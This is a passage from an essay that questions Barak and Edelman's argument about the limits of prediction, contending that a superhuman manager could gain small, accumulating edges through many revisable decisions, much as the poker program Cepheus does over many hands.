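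The existence of a limit on prediction also doesn't show that people have reached it. Weather can only be predicted so far ahead, yet the useful range of forecasts grew by about three days in three decades and may grow by up to five more. In business and politics, nobody has even a rough estimate of how far ahead skill still helps.

Barak and Edelman's argument is strongest for decisions that a leader makes once and cannot revise, such as a merger whose results take ten years to appear. Much of strategy involves repeated decisions that can be revised. A company that can't predict next year's market can still set thousands of prices, notice mistakes sooner than its rivals and change course every week. Each decision may give a superhuman manager only a slight edge, as each hand of poker does for Cepheus, but the edges add up if the decisions are numerous and their errors mostly independent.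 Repetition gives much less protection against bad luck if one misjudgment about the market affects every decision.
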